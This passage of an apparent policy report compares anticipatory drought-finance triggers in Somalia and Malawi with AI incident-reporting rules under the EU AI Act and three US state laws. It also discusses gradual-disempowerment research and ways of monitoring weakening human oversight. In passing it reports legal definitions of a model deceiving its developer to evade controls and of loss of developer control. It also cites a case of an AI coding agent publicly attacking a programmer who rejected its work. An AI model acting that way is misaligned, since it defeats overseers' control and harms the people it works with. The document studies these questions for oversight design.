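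OCHA then tried to make early funding automatic. Under the plan for Somalia, the trigger is met when projections put more than 20 percent of the population in Phase 3 or worse, and either that share is projected to rise by a further 5 percent or more than 2.5 percent of people are projected to be in Phase 4 or worse. In June 2020 the projection was 22 percent, and the UN fund CERF released $15 million. The trigger was met again in February 2021, when analysts expected 21.5 percent of Somalis to be in Phase 3 or worse and 3.2 percent in Phase 4. CERF allocated $20 million to help 661,166 people, or about $30 per person.

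OCHA and its partners had planned for drought, but in 2020 the main causes of hunger were locusts, floods and Covid-19. *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, a working paper on the pilot, concluded that the lack of a drought-specific trigger had led to ambiguity. For slow harm, not tying the trigger to drought can also be an advantage. Nobody had to prove which hazard was making people hungry, and cash or clean water helps in any case. The disadvantage is that hunger projections usually come later than rainfall forecasts, when there may be no time left to distribute seed.

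The trigger has a larger problem in a country where hunger persists. By 2026 about a third of Somalis faced acute hunger, far above the 20 percent threshold. If more than 2.5 percent of the population is also in Phase 4, the country will meet the trigger at every quarterly update until conditions improve. The fund could require a sharp rise instead, but it would then ignore a crisis that stayed equally severe each year. It would be better to keep the anticipatory money for sudden deterioration and use a regular budget to address persistent hunger.

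The February 2021 funding, meant to get ahead of the drought, was also small. The $20 million was less than 1 percent of the $2.2 billion that the medical charity MSF says donors provided for Somalia in 2022. It may have helped the people who received it, but it is unlikely to have much changed the overall effects of a drought that lasted until 2023.

### Malawi's missed payout

An indicator trigger can also fail to activate during a crisis. African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency, runs an insurance pool for governments. It uses rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought will affect, and pays if the estimate is high enough. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. A drought followed, and the government declared a national emergency in April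 2016. A month later, the World Food Programme estimated that 6.5 million people needed help.

ARC's model put the number affected at only 20,000, so no payment was due. Investigators then visited farms and found that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days. The technicians who set up the model had assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140 days, as African Risk Capacity explains. The rain that year came at particularly bad times for the faster crop. When the technicians changed only the type of maize in the model, the estimate rose to two million people, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*.

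In November 2016, seven months after the emergency declaration, Malawi's finance minister announced a payout of about $8.1 million. EnviroNews Nigeria (2016) reported that ARC still had to approve the government's spending plan before releasing the money. The payout came to about $1.25 for each of the 6.5 million people in need.

ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* called the policy an experiment that had failed Malawi, and blamed defects in the model, the data and the process. ARC replied in effect that the model was sound and one input was wrong. That distinction matters for repairing the system, because officials can check every year what farmers are planting. But for Malawi, which had bought protection against a hungry year, a sound model with a wrong assumption about which maize farmers planted was no better than a bad model.

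The mistake may also recur as the climate gradually changes. Farmers who expect shorter rains have good reason to plant faster-maturing crops, which can alter the link between rainfall and hunger that the trigger depends on. ARC corrected the error because people on the ground could see that the estimate was absurd, but they might not have noticed an estimate that was wrong by half. An insurance policy could require an independent review within, say, 30 days whenever a harvest survey and the model's estimate differ by more than a set amount.

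Basis risk includes both false alarms and misses, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose serious droughts occur in 20 years out of 100. A strict trigger catches 14 of them and also fires in 8 years without a serious drought, while a looser one catches 18 and fires in 20 such years. With the earlier figures, each correct activation gains $8 million and each false alarm loses $2 million. Over the century, the strict trigger gains 14 × 8 − 8 × 2 = $96 million and the looser one 18 × 8 − 20 × 2 = $104 million. The looser trigger is therefore better, even though more than half of its activations are false alarms.

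ARC paid Malawi again in August 2024, providing $11.2 million to support more than 350,000 households after an El Niño drought, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. That is about $32 a household. But ARC pays at the end of the season, according to Capacity4dev, the European Commission's site on development. The money can arrive before the hungriest months, but too late to save the crop.

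### How well early action has worked in droughts

Studies of early action in droughts give little evidence on whether early aid works better than the same aid delivered a few months later. In Ethiopia, a research company surveyed people who had received early aid, and more than 60 percent reported a better quality of life. The survey covered only recipients, so it cannot show whether the aid helped more because it came early.

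In the Philippines, FAO combined El Niño forecasts with records of past crop damage to find the farming communities most at risk, and authorities gave them cash and help with irrigation. An FAO speaker said in UNDRR's *From data to decisions* (2026) that diets improved and that each dollar spent avoided up to $4.39 in losses. "Up to" suggests that this was the best result rather than the average. If the figure describes a season in which the drought arrived, the cost-loss rule gives a break-even probability of 1 ÷ 4.39, or about 23 percent, so even this result would not justify acting on a one-in-five chance of drought.

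The study of Somalia's 2020 pilot used documents, observation of meetings and 24 interviews to examine how the process worked. These methods can show that a trigger was confusing, but not whether families ate better because the money came early.

An agency could test the effect of timing. If it can help only half of the eligible villages when the trigger is met, it could choose them by lottery and give the others the same amount three months later. If earlier aid works better, the first group should end the season with more animals, less debt and healthier children. Agencies seldom have enough money to help every village at once. If one did, the delay would be hard to justify.

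### Who has money set aside

The two main international emergency funds both began by funding response and later added anticipatory action. CERF, the UN fund, has one window for new crises and sudden deteriorations, and another for long crises that donors have neglected. A drought can qualify for the first once it has clearly become worse, or for the second once appeals have gone unanswered. Neither window suits a crisis that is about to worsen, so CERF initially committed up to $140 million to pilot anticipatory action for droughts, floods, cyclones and disease. This spending must still meet the fund's life-saving criteria, so work on the long-term causes of hunger probably needs funding from other budgets.

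The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's disaster fund similarly separates money for response from money for early action. A national society can ask for money to respond to a flood or to a slow crisis that has become acute. It can also have an early action protocol approved in advance and receive money when a forecast meets the trigger. Protocols work most simply for storms, because a society preparing for drought has to decide which of several forecasts should release the money.

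Pre-arranged finance is a small part of crisis funding. Development Initiatives' *Falling short* describes it as money that donors or insurers commit before a crisis and release for a set purpose when a trigger is met. It includes insurance, emergency credit and anticipatory action. In 2022 it made up 1.1 percent of international crisis financing, up from 0.5 percent in 2017, according to the Center for Global Development. Centre for Disaster Protection's *New report shows pre-arranged financing accounted for just 2.7% of the total* (2023) gives a higher share for 2021. The two figures probably rest on different methods, so they are not evidence that the share fell between 2021 and 2022.

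The total has since grown, reaching a record $9.4 billion in 2024, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The State of Pre-Arranged Financing for Disasters*. But low-income countries and fragile and conflict-affected countries each received less than 7 percent of international pre-arranged finance. Somalia belongs to both groups. This may be partly because insurance and credit are easier to arrange for governments that can pay premiums and keep good records.

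Aid cuts have made warnings less useful because there is less money to release in response. RFI's *Somalia* (2026) reported that in May 2026 food aid was reaching only 12 percent of the six million people facing acute hunger in Somalia, and that more than 200 health and nutrition centres had closed. MSF said donors had made about $300 million available, roughly 14 percent of the 2022 total, though comparing part of a year with a full year somewhat overstates the fall. "The world cannot wait for a famine declaration before acting," an MSF coordinator said in Dhacdo's *Somalia ‘coming close to another famine’ amid conflict and climate shocks* (2026).

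Funding cuts can also weaken the warnings. Somalia's trigger relies on projections from FAO's unit and FEWS NET, so a donor that stopped funding them could disable the trigger as well as reduce the money tied to it. Less obviously, clinic closures can distort the data. Warsame and colleagues used admissions for malnutrition treatment to estimate death rates where no one had done a survey. When a clinic closes, its admissions fall to zero, so the district may look healthier in the data even though its children have lost treatment.

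## What counts as an incident in AI law

Legislators who regulate advanced AI can require a company to act after an incident, or they can require action at fixed intervals or when a measurement reaches a set level. Legislators face the same choice in disaster law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use both approaches, but the EU defines an incident differently from the three states. The EU's definition depends on the kind of harm an AI system has caused. For the largest harms, the states also require enough of the harm to have arisen from "a single incident".

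### The reporting rules side by side

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, policing and medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The state laws cover "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

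The table compares these duties. It draws on the European Commission's *Article 73* (including the July 2026 amendments), AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (which rewrote the state's RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Law | Harm required | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
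|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
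| EU, models with systemic risk | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
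| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

Two of the four types of critical safety incident require at least one death or bodily injury. In the first, someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. In the second, the developer loses control of the model. The third type is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has a much higher threshold. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

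California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can begin once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators won the stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The lower standard of proof could help with gradual harm, which is often confirmed late.

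### What the EU means by a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table. The definition has no minimum number of victims, and a malfunction can last for months. A provider could therefore have to report a fault with no clear start date.

However, someone has to connect the harm to a particular AI system. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident. If neither is looking for gradual problems, they may never become aware of one, and the 15-day period would not start.

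The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025), but it does not seem to have been published.

The July 2026 amendments did not change the definition or deadlines, but they made the start date confusing. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article took effect, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk now start later. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a provider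 could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. EU legislators explained in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption for older systems could matter for slow harm, because a system can become less accurate as the people it assesses change, even if its design stays the same.

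Providers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents. Article 55, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets them show compliance through a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the reporting template: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

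These rules suit continuing harm better than a rule requiring a single report would. A problem that lasted a year would produce about 13 updates, which officials could compare. But the updates begin only after the company has recognized a serious incident.

### How "single incident" entered the state laws

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. This means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or that property losses exceed $1 billion, with all the harm "arising from a single incident". The law also specifies what the model must do in that incident:

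- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft, as of 8 July 2025, covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" but required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By 5 September, legislators had lowered the number to 50 and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee wrote in its September analysis that they had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It mentioned "narrowing and refining various definitions" but did not single out these words or explain why they were deleted.

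Legislators narrowed the reporting duty in other ways too. The July draft covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged property. The enacted law requires a death or bodily injury in both cases.

The deleted words would have made it easier to add up repeated harm. If a model stole $5 million a week for five years, a court could have treated the $1.3 billion total as the result of one course of conduct. Under the enacted text, the developer can argue that there were 260 thefts, each far below $1 billion.

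A court could still read "single incident" broadly, as in Covéa's dispute, where the whole Covid-19 outbreak counted as one catastrophe. But that contract was worded more loosely, and when legislators delete a phrase, judges often infer that the legislators meant to exclude what it covered.

The narrower wording is defensible because the state laws are about catastrophes, and a developer can more easily judge whether its model might cause one large disaster than add up small harms across millions of users. The New York law also leaves other legal duties in place, so smaller or more gradual harms may fall under consumer, privacy or criminal law.

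The single-incident test is harder to reconcile with the lenient test of cause, under which a model must contribute materially to the harm but need not be its only cause. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that an earlier version of New York's bill would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Slow harm usually has several causes, so the newer test removes one of the main obstacles to recognizing it, but the other remains because the total is still limited to a single incident.

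New York and Illinois adopted California's final wording. Governor Hochul signed New York's amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because the same companies operate in all three states.

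### Where the reports go

California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies. This makes sense for a chemical weapon or an attack on a power grid, because these agencies know how to coordinate a fast response. They are less obviously suited to gradual harm.

An earlier version of New York's law would also have had companies report to an emergency agency, the state's homeland security and emergency services division, as well as to the attorney general, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended law instead creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers on a continuing basis. That experience may help the office notice slow trends, but it will not receive reports until 2027.

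All three states require the reporting form to include the date of the incident. A company can easily date a cyberattack, but someone reporting a gradual loss of control would have trouble giving a date, as Newtok's council did with FEMA.

### Definitions for collecting incidents

Organizations that only collect information about incidents can use broader definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its list of harms resembles the EU's. "Circumstance" could include an ongoing condition, and "series of events" could include repeated small harms that no state law would add together. The OECD uses a separate category, "AI hazard", for situations that could plausibly lead to an incident.

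The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged harms and near misses in which someone implicates an AI system, so it requires less proof than the laws do. But its editors rely largely on published reports, which they group by incident. A harm that no journalist has described as an incident is unlikely to appear, for much the same reason that slow disasters are missing from EM-DAT.

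The European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's work. That could make data easier to compare across countries, but a broader definition in a database does not require companies to report anything new.

### Duties that need no incident

Many of the other duties in these laws follow a calendar or begin when a company releases a model. In the three states, large developers must publish a framework that includes their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply. Such a threshold can serve as an indicator trigger, because a test result can lead to new safeguards before anything has gone wrong.

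Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders could compare successive versions to see whether a company had gradually relaxed its limits. But they would miss changes in how strictly the company applied the same wording, and a company might consider each of several small revisions too minor to need a justification.

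Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A California developer only has to notify the state of a different schedule, but a New York developer needs the state office's agreement. A series of summaries could show that staff were checking less and less of a model's work, if the developer measured this each time. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so only officials could follow the trend.

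The state frameworks and assessments don't depend on an incident having occurred, but they only have to address catastrophic risk, which the laws define by reference to a single incident. They should therefore cover a slow weakening of oversight that could end in one disaster. Developers can choose whether to include harm that becomes catastrophic only when added up over several years.

The EU's duty to assess systemic risks is broader. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" and does not mention incidents. A provider could use this assessment to examine a gradual change in how people depend on its model. According to the European Commission, providers must also consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.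 But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Each provider also assesses its own models, so if ten companies each contributed a little to a risk, each might judge its contribution too small to be serious.

The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting information about how their products perform in use, a duty called post-market monitoring. This could reveal a slowly rising error rate or a growing gap between how a system treats two groups of people. But a provider that compares each year only with the previous one could miss a steady decline. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. These could recommend using the system's performance at launch as a fixed baseline.

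Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California legislators dropped a plan to require audits from 2030. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has met its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, and will assess its internal controls. Successive audits could therefore show controls weakening over several years. They are less likely to reveal harm to the public, because a developer can follow its framework while its models cause harm that the framework doesn't cover.

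State officials will have to publish annual summaries of the incidents they have reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials in New York and Illinois must also include other information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes they recommend to the law, so they could report a worrying trend that has not produced an incident. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it has no duty to reconsider "catastrophic risk" or the words "single incident".

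## Gradual AI failures that an incident trigger would miss

Incident laws work only if someone recognizes an incident. Some researchers think the most serious harm from AI could build up over years without an incident, as people slowly lose influence over their economies and governments. If that happened, companies could report everything the EU and the three states require, and officials would still have no warning.

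### Two accounts of gradual failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. A government that relies on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the government would have less reason to do so, and a general strike would no longer threaten it.

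Gradual AI failures can happen without anything malfunctioning. A company that replaces its accountants with cheaper software is making an ordinary business decision, and so are the competitors that follow. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop the process even if they notice it, because economic, political and cultural systems influence one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that gain from replacing workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

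Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms could accumulate until society can no longer absorb a shock. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" view, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. In her illustration, set in 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

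Kasirzadeh's account therefore ends with an event. If that event were a grid failure, an incident trigger would fire on the day the power went out. Investigators might then blame the grid failure alone, even though a healthier society could have recovered from it within a week. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never produce such an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

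Neither account specifies when officials should act. Kasirzadeh suggests basing thresholds on past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves the values to later work. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from the shares of labour and other capital. But AI's share could rise without people losing influence if they taxed the proceeds and decided together how to spend them.

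### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts are technologically deterministic and treat society as too passive. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and open conflict.

His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organize more effectively than earlier ones because many are highly skilled. He also expects countries to diverge, with the EU perhaps absorbing job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protection. He therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks rather than one smooth decline. He uses "social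 singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI is strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists.

Jedlička is right that a long, unopposed decline needs explaining, but he somewhat overstates how smooth the two accounts are. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. Jedlička's own examples show that people fight back but not that they win, and he concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he does not estimate how likely any of these futures is.

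Jedlička's critique also gives governments a reason to measure gradual harm. People can organize against layoffs because they know who lost a job and when, but they are much less likely to organize against a slow decline in how carefully officials check an AI system's work. Jedlička himself cites fossil fuels as a technology whose dangers may become clear only after people depend on it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, goes further, arguing that visible crises will crowd out slow problems altogether, but supports this only with a simulation.

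### A test on ten incidents

The two accounts are mostly about the future, but incident rules can already miss harm that accumulates. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten documented cases. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. whether AI was a cause;
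2. whether existing rules exclude the case, as they often do for military uses;
3. whether it belongs to a short list of emergencies, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a developer's loss of control;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor judges them as a group;
5. whether the harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale;
6. whether containing it requires countries to coordinate;
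7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others; and
8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere.

Five cases led to escalation, the strongest response: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualized deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to an alert. In one, researchers found an exposed database, and in the other, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. The procedure discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

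The fourth criterion, grouping, raised the severity rating for accumulated harm. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate only level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, but they rated the whole series as severe. They treated the psychological harm the same way. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to group computer failures that have the same root cause.

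The result depended on more than grouping. Gomez and colleagues report that, by the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no rule for combining categories. The assessors seem to have judged the total severe enough, and another team might have disagreed.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the small sample. They also tested their own procedure on cases that someone had already identified, so the exercise cannot show how many slow harms are never identified. It is good evidence of how incident rules can fail, but not of how often they fail.

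They identify four faults in current rules. Most apply only after harm is confirmed, but a developer may see its model help with a weapon and never learn what the user did next. The rules also treat each incident separately. Some rely on legal tests that a developer cannot apply to its own data, such as whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law. Finally, the rules treat continuing harm as a discrete event.

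### Harm that never starts or stops

Gomez and colleagues call this kind of continuing harm a "standing condition". Their examples include psychological harm from chatbots and a gradual loss of reliable information. Citing OpenAI, they report that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. They also cite a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which measured "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. The study found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

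Neither figure shows how much harm chatbots cause. If 500,000 people are 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, it has about 700 million users, and many of them would have a mental health crisis in any given week even without a chatbot. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The Claude study measured the potential for harm in conversations, not what happened to users afterwards.

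Even if researchers established the cause, an incident trigger would handle the harm badly. The harm affects users in many countries every week, so it always meets the tests for international spread. A regulator would either ignore this and never act, or treat it as a trigger and be in a permanent emergency, much like Somalia under its hunger trigger in years when the country never drops below the threshold. Grouping the cases would create one large incident that nobody could close. Gomez and colleagues' procedure escalated the psychological harm once, but it gives no reason to escalate again, or to stop, if another 500,000 people show the same signs the following week.

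### Start, cause, baseline and count

A gradual loss of human control would be even harder to detect. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to draft its decisions, and staff check each draft. They change 10 percent of the drafts in the first year but only 4 percent ten years later. The drafts may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading them closely.

If the staff have stopped reading closely, nobody can say when they stopped. The agency could report the first time it wrongly refused someone, but that would show when one mistake happened, not when the checking declined.

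The cause is also hard to establish. The AI's explanations may have become more convincing while managers cut staff and set a target of three minutes per case. For both deepfakes and psychological harm, Gomez and colleagues found it impossible to say whether the harm from a single interaction would have occurred without AI. A law that required only a material contribution to the harm would solve part of this problem, but the developer and the agency could still blame each other.

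The agency's baseline would shift too. A drop from 10 to 4 percent over ten years is about 9 percent a year, or less than one percentage point, so no annual report would look alarming. After ten years, the agency would also have lost its best comparison, because few of its staff would ever have decided a case without AI.

Much of the harm would go uncounted. Some people who are wrongly refused don't appeal, and the official who hears an appeal may rely on the same software. The resulting low numbers of complaints and corrections could look like success.

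The agency could detect the decline without waiting for a victim. Every three months it could slip 200 drafts with known errors into the normal workload, and withdraw any that staff approved before those drafts could take effect. If staff caught 180 of the errors in the first year and only 120 in the tenth, they would be checking less well, and managers could reduce the caseload without first proving why staff were missing more errors. This would be an indicator trigger with a fixed baseline, so nobody would need to establish when the decline began. It would work for a task with known right answers, but it is much harder to design a similar test for whether voters still influence their government.

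The example shows how an incident trigger could miss a loss of control, but it is not evidence that such losses are common, or that many of them would together cause the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Tolerance bands

Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators continuously monitor the harm from standing conditions and respond when it leaves an agreed range. Companies would first agree on categories, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" only partly overlap. They would then measure continuously instead of running occasional studies, after which someone could set the limits. A company might have to report when the harm spikes suddenly, keeps rising or crosses a fixed level.

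Gomez and colleagues take the idea from finance, which has two versions of it. Firms compare fraud losses with a baseline to detect changes. The Bank of England also requires them to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption. Gomez and colleagues put more weight on detecting change, and write that the useful trigger is an abnormal shift in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, rather than its presence.

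This would end the permanent alarm, but a baseline set today would count today's harm as normal. If 500,000 people a week is already too many, a test that only detects change won't show that. Regulators therefore also need a ceiling, and crossing it should lead to a different response than a spike does. A spike could trigger an urgent investigation, while harm that stayed above the ceiling could require the company to publish a plan and a date for reducing it.

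### Rates and totals

A rise in reported incidents may only mean that more people are using AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined self-driving cars in California, where companies that test them must report every collision and the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, had at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series rose and fell almost independently, with a correlation of 0.12. Incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though this could be due to chance.

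A falling rate can also hide growing harm. If 0.07 percent of 700 million users are at risk, that is 490,000 people. If the rate falls to 0.06 percent while the number of users grows to a billion, 600,000 are at risk, even though the product has become safer for each user. A regulator needs the rate to judge the product and the total to plan mental health services.

Abraham and colleagues' other case, deepfakes, shows how harm can become normal without a spike. They studied 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025, and adjusted the monthly counts for media attention and for the popularity of eight software projects that people can use to make deepfakes. The adjusted level rose in March 2022, while the unadjusted counts did not surge until 2023. The adjusted level stayed high for 43 months, but no month was extreme enough to count as an outbreak, so an alarm set to detect outbreaks would not have gone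 off during that time.

Software popularity is a weak proxy for the number of deepfakes people make, so the exact date is less certain than the general pattern. Abraham and colleagues propose that experts use the statistics to decide which phase a harm has reached, from no known cases through rapid expansion to a persistent but controlled problem. They do not want a formula to make such decisions alone. Experts can correct for poor data, but they can take months to agree. Legislators could limit the delay by deciding in advance what each phase requires, much as US forage payments follow from the class that officials assign on the drought map.

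### Capability thresholds and the pace of progress

Developers' capability thresholds can also trigger action without an incident. They suit dangers that come from what one model can do, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, but they are less useful for gradual disempowerment, which depends on how many companies and governments use AI and what work they hand over to it. A model that passed every safety test could still replace millions of workers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore places much of the management of this risk downstream of AI development, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

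A developer could also track the speed of AI progress and add safeguards once it had doubled and stayed there for, say, six months. Requiring a sustained change would avoid false alarms from one impressive model. The developer would need to compare the pace with a fixed baseline, because a pace that grew by 30 percent a year would double within three years but never be double the previous year's. This test wouldn't measure how much influence people had lost, but it might give a useful early warning, because faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

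### Who holds the data and who can act

Developers hold most of the data on conversations with their models and have little incentive to report bad news about them. Gomez and colleagues call the result "detection asymmetry". A developer can see warning signs but not what happens to the user later, while a doctor may see the harm but not the conversations. This asymmetry is a good reason for mandatory reporting, as Gomez and colleagues argue.

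Developers' data would not be enough, however. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence operations, which developers would not have found by sharing data with each other. For the changes that concern Kulveit and colleagues, tax offices and statistical agencies may have better evidence, such as the share of national income that people earn by working.

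Whoever sets the baseline has a lot of influence over the result. A company that begins measuring only after its product has hundreds of millions of users will probably treat the first year it measures as normal. Without common definitions, each developer in effect chooses its own starting point. A regulator could set the same baseline year and method for all developers, and require them to recalculate old figures whenever they change a definition.

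Even a good indicator helps only if someone can respond to it. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed a person in 2018, which it could do because it controlled the whole fleet. Nobody controls deepfake software in the same way, because people have copied it thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after later measures such as the EU AI Act. This is only weak evidence for rules on platforms, since incidents were still rare in 2020, but it fits the idea that a rule works best when it applies to a company that can carry it out.

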